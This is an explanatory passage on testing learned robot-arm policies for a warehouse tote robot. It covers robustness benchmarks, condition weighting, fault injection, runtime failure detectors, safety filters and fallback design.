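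Many of these policies score well under new lighting because they use a second camera on the wrist, which sees the object from close up and is less affected by the light in the room. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, but success fell to almost nothing when both cameras were blacked out. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera also did much worse under new lighting, scoring 68.2%. For the tote robot, a good lighting result might therefore depend on a wrist-camera lens that dust or a dangling label could cover.

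Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop of the seven changes, but mostly because the policies were not using the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with no instruction as with one, and did much worse only on the Long suite. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm usually kept fetching the original object. A tote robot with this weakness could pass every paraphrase test and still deliver its usual tote of detergent when someone asks for the tote of solvent.

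Changing the layout also combines two different tests. For five of the policies, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene reduced success only slightly, while moving the target reduced it a lot. Averaging the two results would suggest that these policies were moderately robust to layout changes, when in fact they were good at ignoring clutter and poor at finding an object that had moved.

### Several changes at once

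Testing one change at a time shows which change caused a drop. In a loading bay, though, poor evening light and a badly stacked pallet can easily coincide. To see how changes combine, Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT with pairs drawn from six kinds of change, 2,000 times per condition. They define a "compositionality gap", which has the same sign as

$$s_{11}\,s_{00}-s_{10}\,s_{01}$$

where $s_{00}$ is the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ are the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ is the rate with both. The gap is zero if each change cuts success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. They found that it was consistently negative, so two changes together did more damage than their separate effects predict.

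Suppose the tote robot succeeds in 99% of normal jobs, 80% of jobs with a displaced tote and 90% of jobs in dim light. If the two changes affected success independently, it would succeed in 0.80 × 0.90 / 0.99, or about 73%, of jobs with both. A measured rate of 60% would mean that the combination causes extra failures, perhaps because the policy can locate a displaced tote only in good light.

Nobody can test every combination. If each of seven changes is either absent or present at one of five levels, there are 6⁷, or 279,936, possible conditions. A tester with a real robot and a few weeks would do better to measure each change separately and then test the combinations that occur on site. Software can search a simulator for other combinations that cause failures.

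### Results in late 2026

Newer policies handle varied conditions better than those of 2025, but a clear gap remains between their performance on standard and varied tasks. In October 2026, Ma and colleagues reported that ABot-M0, a policy they had trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, succeeded in 96.75% of standard episodes and, with no extra training, in 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus variants (8,027 of 10,030). The best of the ten policies that Fei and colleagues initially tested had scored 69.6% on the same variants. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports 85.1% for a policy that also receives a worked demonstration of the task.

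The totals say little about what a policy can handle. The first three policies in this table have nearly the same total and very different weaknesses:

| Policy | Camera view | Starting pose | Image noise | Lighting | Background | Total, all seven kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leap-VLA | 77.2% | 68.4% | 82.6% | 53.5% | 55.6% | 69.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4% | 31.9% | 75.8% | 88.7% | 93.3% | 69.6% |
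| w²VLA | 9.8% | 59.9% | 88.1% | 87.0% | 87.5% | 69.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 90.2% | 94.9% | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| π0.5 | 72.0% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 84.6% |

*Leap-VLA* (2026) attributes its unusual pattern to a policy that relies on geometry and motion but has overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images. The w²VLA and π0.5 figures come from *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which introduces w²VLA and quotes the π0.5 figures from another paper. w²VLA works out where an object is in the image and learns how to move the arm towards that part of the image, which works only if the camera doesn't move. In this test, it was also helped by getting the outlines of objects directly from the simulator.

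Leap-VLA is a poor choice for a warehouse with skylights and a rigidly mounted camera, and w²VLA is a poor choice for one where cameras are often repositioned. A buyer who saw only the totals would have no reason to prefer either model.

Improvements are just as uneven. *StellaVLA* outperformed a similar policy that receives no demonstration by 23.5 percentage points under new camera views but by only 0.1 under new layouts, because the positions in its demonstration no longer matched the scene. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared a new training method with a baseline on the same 1,506 variants, using two underlying models. With one model, only the new method succeeded on 71 camera variants and only the baseline succeeded on 9. With the other, the counts were 31 and 28, a difference that chance could easily produce. Comparing policies on identical variants is much more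 reliable than comparing two separate averages.

Most of these tests run each variant only once. A category average over more than 1,000 variants is still fairly precise, but it can't show whether a policy that succeeded on a particular variant would succeed again.

### Training on varied layouts

When a policy fails because objects have moved, an obvious response is to move the objects during training. RageVLA, which Singh and Kanjilal released in November 2026, takes this approach further than most. Their software cuts each human demonstration into phases such as approaching, grasping and placing. It then moves the objects and furniture, shifts each phase of the movement to match, and runs the result in a simulator. Keeping only the successful attempts left 132,610 training examples. The software also moves tasks to other rooms and tables, and a language model rewords the instructions.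 The policy receives a list of objects and their positions, along with information from the images.

RageVLA scored 72% on LIBERO-PRO, while π0.5, the best earlier policy on the leaderboard, scored 53%. On the tests with moved objects or changed tasks, RageVLA averaged 55% and π0.5 averaged 11%, though the confusion over instructions probably makes π0.5's figure too low.

The policy probably learned something general about locating objects. Singh and Kanjilal did not copy any layout or instruction from LIBERO-PRO, and the benchmark's swapped layouts are only a few of the many that random placement can produce. In a separate test, they left the camera images unchanged but gave the policy the wrong position for each object. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, whereas a policy replaying memorised movements would have been unaffected.

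RageVLA may have mainly learned a new test, because it improved on the kinds of variation included in its training. That training never changed the colour or texture of objects, and RageVLA succeeded 45% of the time on long tasks with altered objects, compared with 92% for π0.5. Its detector recognises only the objects in LIBERO, and it needs the camera's exact position. All the results come from simulation and a single training run.

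Fei and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 examples from the software that generates LIBERO-Plus. Success under new camera views rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but under new starting poses it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Overall success rose by 11.6 percentage points, and most of that gain came from the camera views.

A further test by Singh and Kanjilal helps to separate the two readings. They moved the target object by set distances along the two axes of the table and ran 200 episodes at each distance:

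| Displacement | π0.5, first axis | RageVLA, first axis | π0.5, second axis | RageVLA, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.5% | 100% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 94.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% | 18.5% | 83.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% | 7.0% | 49.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% | 0% | 26.0% |

Part of the drop at the largest distances is due to the benchmark itself. At 35 centimetres, half the episodes are impossible for any policy, mostly because the object is out of reach or the basket is no longer on the table. Without those episodes, RageVLA succeeds in 83% of trials on the first axis and 52% on the second.

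These results are strong evidence that RageVLA doesn't merely fit the benchmark's layouts. They don't show that it would handle unfamiliar kinds of change, because its training had already placed objects throughout the arm's reach. They support only the conclusion that it handles changes in the positions of familiar objects in familiar scenes. Moving the camera might well make it fail, since the positions it gets for everything would be wrong, and LIBERO-PRO has no camera test.

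Training a policy on the changes it will be tested on is fine if those are the changes the buyer wants to know about. If totes in the warehouse shift by up to 20 centimetres, a seller who trains and tests the robot across that range has done what the buyer needs. The result becomes misleading when the seller presents it as evidence about changes that nobody tested. A buyer can guard against this by keeping a few kinds of change secret until the acceptance trial.

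### Real robots at many sites

Some of the same weaknesses appear on real hardware. Tsagkas and colleagues trained policies on a small robot arm to do one thing with each object, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back. They then swapped the instructions, so that the arm was told to rotate the banana. The score for π0.5 fell from 95.8% to 38.2%, usually because the arm went to the right object but repeated the action it had been trained to do with it. The experiment was small, with six attempts at each combination, and gave partial credit for choosing the right object.

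Testing real robots in many places is expensive, and no two sites can reproduce each other's scenes exactly. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to reproduce scenes across sites by comparing policies in pairs. An evaluator at one of seven universities sets up any scene and task. They run two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which, and then say which did better. The scene can change completely between pairs, because only the two attempts within a pair have to match.

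A statistical model turns these preferences into a ranking. In its basic form, the chance that policy A beats policy B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

where θ is each policy's estimated ability. Atreya and colleagues add terms for the difficulty of the task, since a task that is too hard or too easy for both policies says little about which is better. From 612 comparisons of seven policies, they got a ranking closer to the one from exhaustive testing than conventional evaluation at a single site produced.

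A ranking does not show whether the best policy is good enough, because the formula depends only on the difference between policies' abilities. Suppose evaluators prefer whichever policy succeeds and toss a coin when both succeed or both fail. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would then beat one that succeeds 5% of the time in 52.5% of comparisons, and a policy at 98% would beat one at 93% equally often. Atreya and colleagues also collect a progress score for each attempt, which helps, but evaluators choose the tasks freely, so the average score would not describe performance in any particular workplace.

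The largest project of this kind is *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight AI systems on four types of robot in September and October 2026. It reports 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts and factories, and finds that all eight systems struggled to complete open-ended tasks reliably.

They also gave the trainable policies 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, recorded at the test site on the same robot. Even then, no policy completed any of the five tasks on a humanoid robot, though average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. The policies' rankings changed substantially between the open comparisons and the tests after this training. Rankings also differed between robots, with an agreement score of 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings. Each robot had its own tasks, so the hardware may not be the only reason for that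 difference. A high place on someone else's leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about the tote robot. The seller needs results from the same arm, trained as it will be for the buyer.

### Variation as part of the job

Most of the simulated tests above start with a standard task and disturb it. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VABAR*, start with the job. They use the term "variational automation" for work in which the goal stays the same while the objects and their positions vary in expected ways, as they do when a robot packs syringes or plugs in cables. Each of their tasks has a defined set of possible arrangements and a probability distribution over them, from which the simulator draws the test cases. They require that:

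- every case is still the same job;
- the objects start in physically possible positions;
- everything the robot needs is within its reach;
- difficulty increases in defined steps;
- the same basic skills, or extensions of them, are enough at each level.

They also want benchmark designers to list what varies, use controlled random seeds so that others can repeat a test, and publish harder versions under new version numbers so that old scores stay comparable. The rule about reach would have excluded many of the impossible episodes in LIBERO-PRO.

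Harder versions of a job reveal large differences in success. A program written by experts fitted gears together in 100% of easy cases and 90% of harder ones, but its success rate at inserting a USB-C connector fell from 86.7% to 30.0%. Each condition had only 30 cases. The harder level also usually changes several things at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. The simulator mattered too. On the harder cable-routing task, the same program succeeded 46.7% of the time in one simulator and 5.0% in another. Xie and colleagues want benchmark results to predict real-world success, but so far they have reported only results from simulation.

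These rules suit the tote robot, with one exception. Removing unreachable objects makes a comparison between policies fair, but in a real warehouse a tote will sometimes be out of reach, and the robot should leave it and call someone. A tester should keep such cases and score them separately, because a robot that lunges for a tote it can't reach may be dangerous.

### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

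An overall success rate is a weighted average of the rates under each condition:

$$S=\sum_k w_k s_k,\qquad \sum_k w_k=1$$

Here $s_k$ is the success rate under condition *k*, and $w_k$ is the share of trials in that condition. If the shares in the test differ from those in the workplace, the test's average will be wrong for the workplace, even if every $s_k$ is exact.

In a benchmark's overall score, the weight of each category of change depends on how many variants the designers made. LIBERO-Plus, for instance, has 1,599 camera variants and 1,076 background variants. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) warns that a plain average of the seven categories is therefore not the benchmark's score. For ABot-M0, the plain average would be 81.2% instead of 80.0%. That difference is small, but a workplace could have a far more uneven mix of changes. ABot-M0's results imply a success rate of 92%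 if nine out of ten changes affect the lighting and the rest affect the camera, but 63% if half affect the camera and half affect the starting pose.

OpenVLA fails every LIBERO-PRO test with moved objects or a changed task. It still scores 52% overall because much of the benchmark keeps both the layout and the task the same, and OpenVLA does well on those tests.

How often displacement occurs can also determine which of two policies is better. In the displacement test, π0.5 succeeded in every normal episode and RageVLA in 96.5%. With a displacement of 14 centimetres along the first axis, π0.5 succeeded in 59.5% of episodes and RageVLA in 88.0%. If every job were either normal or displaced by that much, π0.5 would be the better choice when fewer than about 11% of jobs were displaced. Each condition had 200 episodes, so the true threshold could differ noticeably from 11%.

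Suppose the tote robot succeeds in 99% of normal jobs and 80% of jobs with a displaced tote. If 10% of totes are displaced, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 80%, or 97.1%. If 30% are displaced, it is 93.3%. Over a shift of 480 jobs, the same robot with the same software would fail about 14 times in the first case and 32 times in the second. The seller's advertised 97% could be accurate for a warehouse that stacks its pallets neatly but far too high for this one.

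The buyer can find the right weights by recording how totes arrive for a few weeks, including on night shifts and busy days. The record should include which conditions occur together. Suppose 30% of jobs have a displaced tote and 30% take place in dim light, and the robot succeeds in 90% of jobs with dim light alone and 60% with both problems. If the two problems are unrelated, both occur in 9% of jobs and overall success is 89.6%. If the night shift works in dim light and is also the one that stacks badly, both could occur in 30% of jobs, and overall success would be 87.3%.

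Even a correctly weighted average barely changes when a robot fails in a rare condition. If one job in 1,000 involves a torn tote and the robot fails every one of those jobs, the average drops by only about 0.1 percentage points, although a torn tote could spill its contents on someone. The seller should therefore report the result and the number of trials for each condition, so that the buyer can recalculate the average if the mix of conditions changes and can see any condition in which the robot should not work.

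## Injecting faults and testing the safeguards

Fault injection means deliberately degrading part of a system and recording how the rest responds. A tester might loosen the tote robot's camera bracket, slow the network or fit worn gripper pads, then let the arm continue its usual work. Nothing else in the warehouse changes, so any change in the results comes from the fault. The test covers the safeguards as well as the policy, because people near a faulty arm depend on those safeguards to detect the fault and respond in time.

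### A fault-injection trial

The tester lists the plausible faults and introduces each one at several severities. Mild faults show where trouble begins, and severe ones show whether the safeguards work once the policy can't cope. A plan for the tote robot might look like this (the values are illustrative):

| Fault | How the tester introduces it | Severities | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
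| Sensor drift | turns the camera bracket | 2°, 5°, 10° | put the tote down, then stop for recalibration |
| Delay | holds back commands | 50, 100, 400 milliseconds | slow down, then hold position |
| Lost network | unplugs the cable | 0.1 seconds, 1 second, 1 minute | lower the tote under local control |
| Weak actuator | caps a motor's torque | 90%, 75%, 50% of normal | refuse heavy totes, then stop |
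| Worn gripper | fits worn pads | slight, moderate, severe wear | slow down, and lower the tote if it slips |

For each trial, the tester records when the fault began and whether the system detected it by raising an alarm. The tester also records whether the system contained the fault, meaning that the robot stayed within its limits on force, speed and distance. Finally, the tester records the fallback, which is the reduced or protective behaviour the robot adopted once normal operation was no longer justified.

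A robot can do well on one of these and badly on another. An arm with a loose camera may finish forty jobs in a row without raising an alarm. Those jobs count as successes, but the camera is still loose when a worker walks up to the pallet. Another robot may detect a network failure at once but respond by dropping its tote.

The tester should also start the same fault at different points in the job, because losing the camera while the gripper is empty is a different problem from losing it while the gripper is holding a tote in the air. Some trials should have no fault, to show how often the safeguards interrupt normal work.

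### Eleven kinds of hardware change

*LIBERO-RIG*, released in October 2026, applies the first half of this procedure to simulated robots. It tests nine policies under 11 kinds of hardware change at five severities, with 500 episodes per condition and 881,500 in all. On unaltered hardware, six of the policies succeeded in 95.0% to 97.6% of episodes, while π0 succeeded in 91.9%, MolmoAct in 84.5% and NORA in 83.8%.

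Averaged over the eight policies that ran on all four LIBERO suites, success was 93.2% with normal hardware and 91.4% at the mildest severity. It then fell to 84.5%, 76.7% at the middle severity, 59.1%, and 50.9% at the highest. The average hides large differences between faults:

| Hardware change | Middle severity | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved around the workspace | 20° | 44.8% |
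| Scene camera twisted in place | 10° | 59.6% |
| Robot base shifted and turned | 5 cm and 10° | 69.2% |
| Camera-to-arm calibration wrong | 10° | 75.2% |
| Camera lens changed | 8° of field of view | 77.7% |
| Control loop at the wrong rate | 50 times a second instead of 20 | 78.6% |
| Table raised or lowered | 4 cm | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads shrunk or enlarged | 15% | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera out of position | 4° and 10 mm | 89.0% |
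| Movements too strong or too weak | 20% | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported arm pose | 10 mm and 2° | 93.1% |

The severities are not on a common scale, so the table doesn't prove that a moved camera is worse than a miscalibrated arm in general. The severities also aren't based on measurements of how far real hardware drifts. The gripper test changes only the size of the pads, whereas real worn rubber may lose grip as well as thickness. When the benchmark's makers replayed human demonstrations, shrunken pads made little difference, while enlarged ones caused dropped objects.

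Other control rates had a larger effect. At five commands a second, a quarter of the rate in training, average success fell to 15.3%. At the normal rate, the arm completes about 17% of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the policies learn to command larger movements than they need. At five commands a second, the arm has four times as long to move, so it completes about 64% and overshoots. OpenVLA-OFT kept 9.9% of its normal success rate at this rate, but 80.3% when it took in new images more often.

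The most damaging fault in the project was a delay of 400 milliseconds on every command, which cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97% to 1% in a pilot. *LIBERO-RIG* leaves delay out of its scores because software around the policy can fix it, by waiting for the arm to settle and then planning again. That makes sense for comparing policies, but a buyer also gets the surrounding software and should test for delay to find out whether the seller included the fix. Waiting for the arm to settle also works better in LIBERO, where nothing moves by itself, than beside a person who keeps walking while the arm waits.

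### Faults the camera cannot see

Noise in the reported arm pose had almost no effect. The benchmark corrupted only the copy of the pose sent to the policy, so the controller, which uses the pose to carry out each movement, still moved the arm correctly. The policy also had other inputs, and for most of the policies these included camera images that showed the arm.

A follow-up with OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite tested the two routes separately. With 2 centimetres of noise, success was 96.0% when the noise reached only the policy and 47.0% when it reached the controller's own estimate. Noise of 5 millimetres or less did not noticeably lower success by either route. The comparison used one policy and 100 episodes per noise level, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the gap. On a real arm, a faulty joint sensor would normally corrupt both the policy's input and the controller's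 estimate, so the harmless result in the main table does not justify tolerating a faulty sensor.

The result also depends on the policy. NORA and MolmoAct were unaffected because they don't use the reported pose. X-VLA outputs target positions for the arm instead of distances to move, and it computes those positions from the reported pose, so it lost about 20 percentage points at the highest severity.

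Training on varied images didn't protect against faults that leave the images unchanged. *LIBERO-RIG* compares OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, the version Fei and colleagues trained on altered scenes. Over all severities, OFT-Plus scored higher when the scene camera was twisted (86.7% against 70.1%) or moved (78.7% against 59.0%). It scored slightly lower with a calibration error (66.3% against 67.3%) and with the wrong control rate (65.3% against 66.1%).

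We would expect this from the mechanics. A policy trained on varied images learns to choose the right movement when the scene looks different, but a calibration error sends the arm in the wrong direction without changing how the scene looks. With an error of 10 degrees, a 20-centimetre movement misses its target by 3.5 centimetres unless the policy corrects it. This fault barely affected X-VLA, which had 96.8% success, probably because X-VLA gives the arm a fixed destination, so the arm can keep reducing the remaining error. The policies also differ in other ways, so the benchmark can't prove that this is the reason.

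### Harm during a camera fault

*LIBERO-RIG* records whether the robot finished the task, but not what the arm hit, whether anything detected the fault, or whether the robot recovered. Two faults with the same success rate could therefore pose very different risks to people near the robot.

Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, measured some of this harm. They either turned a camera image black or froze it, so that the policy kept receiving an old picture. In one simulated comparison, they did this to π0.5's wrist camera from the start of each episode:

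| Result | Normal camera | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| Another object moved by more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Force above 100 newtons for at least five steps | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| A joint exceeded its speed limit | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Both faults ruin the success rate, but the frozen image is far more dangerous because it looks normal. At first, the policy's commands stay close to those it would have given with a live image, then diverge as the frozen one becomes outdated. A safeguard that checks only for black images would miss this fault, but one that checks each image's time stamp should catch it.

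The timing of the fault changed the results a great deal. When the wrist image froze after the gripper had closed, success was 69.3% and sustained high force occurred in 2.0% of episodes. A tester who injected the fault only then would have concluded that it was fairly mild.

Suh and colleagues also found that the reported arm pose can help when the wrist camera fails, which tests of pose noise alone would miss. When the wrist image was black from the start, π0.5 completed 21.3% of tasks if it had trained with the pose and none if it had trained without it. When the image went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of episodes with the pose and 28.7% without it. Some faults are therefore worth injecting in pairs, because an input that hardly matters on a robot with no faults can matter once a camera fails.

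On a real arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten normal trials and in nine of ten with the scene camera blacked out. In two of those nine successes, the arm touched something it should not have. Ten trials are too few to establish a rate, but they show that unsafe success, in which a robot completes the task but breaks a safety requirement on the way, can occur on real hardware. The team also tried training with black images and replacing the faulty image data inside the model. Both raised success in some conditions, but both could also increase unintended contact, so a seller who reports only that a fix restored the success rate leaves out its effect on contact.

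### Detecting that something has gone wrong

A time stamp can reveal a frozen camera, but no simple check covers every way a policy can fail. Researchers therefore build runtime failure detectors, which monitor the policy as it works and raise an alarm when its behaviour looks wrong. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes one such detector, Sentinel, which combines two methods.

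The first looks for erratic behaviour. Because many policies plan again before finishing their last plan, two successive plans cover some of the same moments. If the policy is behaving normally, the plans should roughly agree about those moments. Sentinel samples many possible plans each time, measures how far the two sets differ, and adds up the differences over the episode:

$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

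Here *k* is the number of steps between plans, *j* is the number of comparisons so far, and *D̂* measures the difference between the old and new plans over the time steps both cover. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold. Agia set this threshold so that 95% of known successful runs stayed below it.

This method misses failures in which the robot moves steadily but does the wrong thing, such as putting a tote in the wrong place. To catch those, Sentinel also uses a general vision-language model to judge from a video of the attempt whether the robot is making progress. In simulated tests with mostly this kind of failure, the first method alone caught 44% of failures and the two together caught 93%.

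On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. That is encouraging, though a detector that catches 90% of failures would also catch all 10 about a third of the time. The alarm came an average of 9.6 seconds into the attempt. That includes time before anything had gone wrong, so the reaction time was shorter, but the video model alone took an average of 14 seconds to answer a query. Agia intends the video model for failures that don't need an urgent response. The tote robot would need something much faster to protect a person's hand.

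Other detectors are also too slow to use, since even one that is accurate on recordings doesn't help if its alarm comes after the arm has moved. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which also combines two signals and raises an alarm if either crosses its threshold, had to test the competing detectors on recordings because they could not keep up with a working robot.

Buyers can also misread the guarantees that come with such detectors. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the alarm threshold from past successful runs. With a setting of 5%, it guarantees that at most 5% of new successful runs will trigger an alarm, provided those runs are statistically interchangeable with the old ones. It does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch. A knocked camera also breaks the condition, so the limit on false alarms may not hold when the robot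 is faulty.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

False alarms are a problem even when their rate seems low. The tote robot completes about 466 jobs in a shift, so a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about 23 needless interruptions, more than the 14 or so real failures. Staff clearing a false alarm every 20 minutes may well start to ignore the detector or switch it off.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) judges an alarm by what the robot can still do to recover when it goes off. The researchers saved the full state of a simulation every few steps, then tried different responses from each saved moment. Under the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. In 14 of those failures, carrying on from at least one saved moment would probably have succeeded. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, put down anything it held and backed away before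 trying again, raised the number to 34. In some other conditions the same script made recovery less likely, so a fallback needs testing with the policy that will use it.

They also calculated how many false alarms a detector can raise before it does more harm than good, if every alarm stops the attempt and resets the scene. Stopping early avoids the rest of an attempt that would fail, but a false alarm ends one that would succeed and adds a reset. For the two policies they tested, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate was only 2.0% to 3.3%, even for a detector that caught every failure.

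The same calculation for the tote robot gives a stricter limit on false alarms. Suppose every attempt takes one minute, 3% of attempts fail, and a person needs two minutes to reset the scene. A detector that stopped every failure immediately would save time only if it interrupted fewer than about 1.5% of the attempts that would have succeeded, or seven per shift. This calculation covers only time, and if some failures would injure somebody, the buyer should accept many more false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues don't claim to account for that.

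### Delay and coverage

A safety alarm has to arrive before the arm does. If the arm moves at speed *v*, the system takes $T_d$ seconds to detect the fault, and the brakes then slow the arm evenly over $T_b$ seconds, the arm travels

$$x=vT_d+\tfrac{1}{2}vT_b$$

before it stops. At 0.5 metres per second, with 0.2 seconds to detect and 0.3 seconds to brake, that is 10 centimetres plus 7.5 centimetres, or 17.5 centimetres. If detection took a full second, the arm would travel 57.5 centimetres. Halving the speed with the same brakes would reduce the original distance to about 7 centimetres, which is why slowing down is often a sensible first response to a doubtful signal.

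Delay also makes recovery harder. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026), experimenters locked a joint for a while, then released it and let the policy continue with the arm working normally. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, because the arm had strayed further from the positions the policy was trained on.

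Coverage is the share of dangerous faults that the system detects. If dangerous faults occur at a rate λ and coverage is *c*, undetected ones occur at the rate

$$\lambda_{\text{undetected}}=\lambda(1-c)$$

Suppose the tote robot has one dangerous fault every 500 hours. With 99% coverage, one fault goes undetected every 50,000 hours, and with 90% coverage, one every 5,000 hours. If every undetected fault hurt somebody, the robot would need at least 95% coverage to meet the agreed bound of one harmful contact per 10,000 hours.

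Detecting a fault only helps if the system then contains it. If the system detects 99% of dangerous faults but contains only 98% of those it detects, it contains about 97% of all dangerous faults. One then gets through about every 16,800 hours, three times as often as if the system contained every fault it detected.

The mix of faults matters for the same reason as the mix of scenes. Suppose a tester injects 100 examples of each of the five faults, and the system catches all of them except half of the sensor drift examples. Its coverage in the test is 450 out of 500, or 90%. If drift makes up half of the dangerous faults in the warehouse, coverage there is only 75%, and one dangerous fault goes undetected every 2,000 hours. The seller should therefore report coverage for each kind of fault and each severity.

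### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors and changes any command that would break a rule. A common design, the control barrier function, starts from a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, such as the gap between the gripper and an obstacle. If the policy asks for the action *a*, the filter picks the closest action *ã* that meets a condition on how quickly the gap may shrink:

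$$\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\tilde a-a\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,\tilde a)+\alpha\big(h(x)\big)\ge 0$$

Here *x* is the robot's state, *ḣ* is the rate at which the gap changes, and α sets how cautious the filter is. If α(*h*) is 2*h* per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.4 metres per second when the gap is 20 centimetres and up to 0.1 when it is 5 centimetres, with the limit falling to zero at the obstacle.

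A correct filter can still stop the robot from doing its job. It pushes the arm off the path that the policy learned, and the policy may have no idea what to do from there. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real arm by putting an obstacle in its usual path. They ran 20 trials in each condition, with these results for π0.5:

| Training demonstrations | Filter | Trials without a collision | Sponge put in basket | Drawer closed |
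|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual path only | No | 0% | 30% | 45% |
| Usual path only | Yes | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | Yes | 100% | 65% | 75% |
| Several ways round an obstacle | Yes | 100% | 75% | 90% |

Adding the filter greatly reduced the first policy's success rate. But every success without the filter included a collision, so the safe-success rate, which counts only tasks completed without a violation, rose from 0% to 5%. The filter disrupted a second policy, GR00T N1.5, less. Its success rate rose from 35% to 40% on the sponge task, a difference of one trial, and fell from 70% to 40% on the drawer task. A filter's side effects therefore have to be measured with the policy it will protect.

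Training the policy on more paths restored most of the lost success, even when the demonstrations contained no obstacles. It didn't replace the filter, because without the filter the two policies with broader training avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% and 65% of trials, and in 50% and 35% when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

The filter's perfect record covers only the gap it measured. It modelled the end of the arm as an ellipsoid and kept that away from an obstacle located with a depth camera, but it did nothing to keep the elbow away. If somebody knocked the camera, the filter would calculate the wrong gap and act on it. The trials varied the size, type and position of the obstacle. A buyer should add the faults listed above, including a displaced depth camera and a delayed image. Each trial should record the real gap with a separate instrument, because the filter's own log would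 contain any error in its measurements.

### Choosing a fallback

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. *CAPABLE* (2026), which proposes a way to keep an arm working after a joint fault, describes halting as the prevailing practice but "safe but costly", since repairs can be slow and some robots are hard to reach. Halting is usually safe for an arm that is bolted to the floor with nothing in its gripper. The warning about immediate stops in *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* applies once the arm holds a load or touches someone. An arm that freezes while pressing a worker's hand against the conveyor keeps pressing, and a suction gripper that loses power may drop its tote.

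A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how much the right response depends on knowing what has happened. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). In its recall report to the US road-safety regulator that November, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and so tried to leave the traffic lane when it should have stayed where it was.

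Pulling over was a designed safety response, and in many minor collisions it would be better than blocking a lane. Here the danger continued after the first stop, because the car still had to decide whether to stay there and based that decision on a wrong diagnosis. The car could have passed a test that checked only whether it detected a collision and then carried out its fallback.

Learned detectors are not yet good at this kind of diagnosis. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested a detector that also names the type of failure. On a real robot, it named the right type 54% to 57% of the time in settings like those in its training. In unfamiliar settings it was right 13% to 22% of the time, and always guessing the most common type would have been right 20% of the time. A robot that chose its fallback based on that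 diagnosis would often choose the wrong one.

The tote robot is safer with a fallback that is acceptable under several possible diagnoses than with one that requires the right diagnosis. If the arm is carrying a tote and touching nothing else, it can brake while the gripper keeps its hold, then lower the tote slowly if the space below is clear. If a force sensor detects unexpected contact, the arm should stop pushing without making any large movement, and a person should decide how to free whatever it has touched. The tester can check both responses with a dummy hand fitted with force sensors, injecting the same fault while the arm is empty, loaded, and pressed against the hand. The tester can also try restoring the network or the camera during the fallback, because the arm must not start moving again while somebody is still reaching in.

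## Running without resets

Most of the tests described so far reset the scene before each attempt. Running the tote robot for hours without resets shows how well it handles the conditions its earlier attempts leave behind and how often a person has to help.

### What a reset hides

If a misplaced tote would block later jobs, a simulator that resets the scene records one failure instead of several. A reset also frees a stuck robot, for example one with its gripper wedged under the edge of the pallet.

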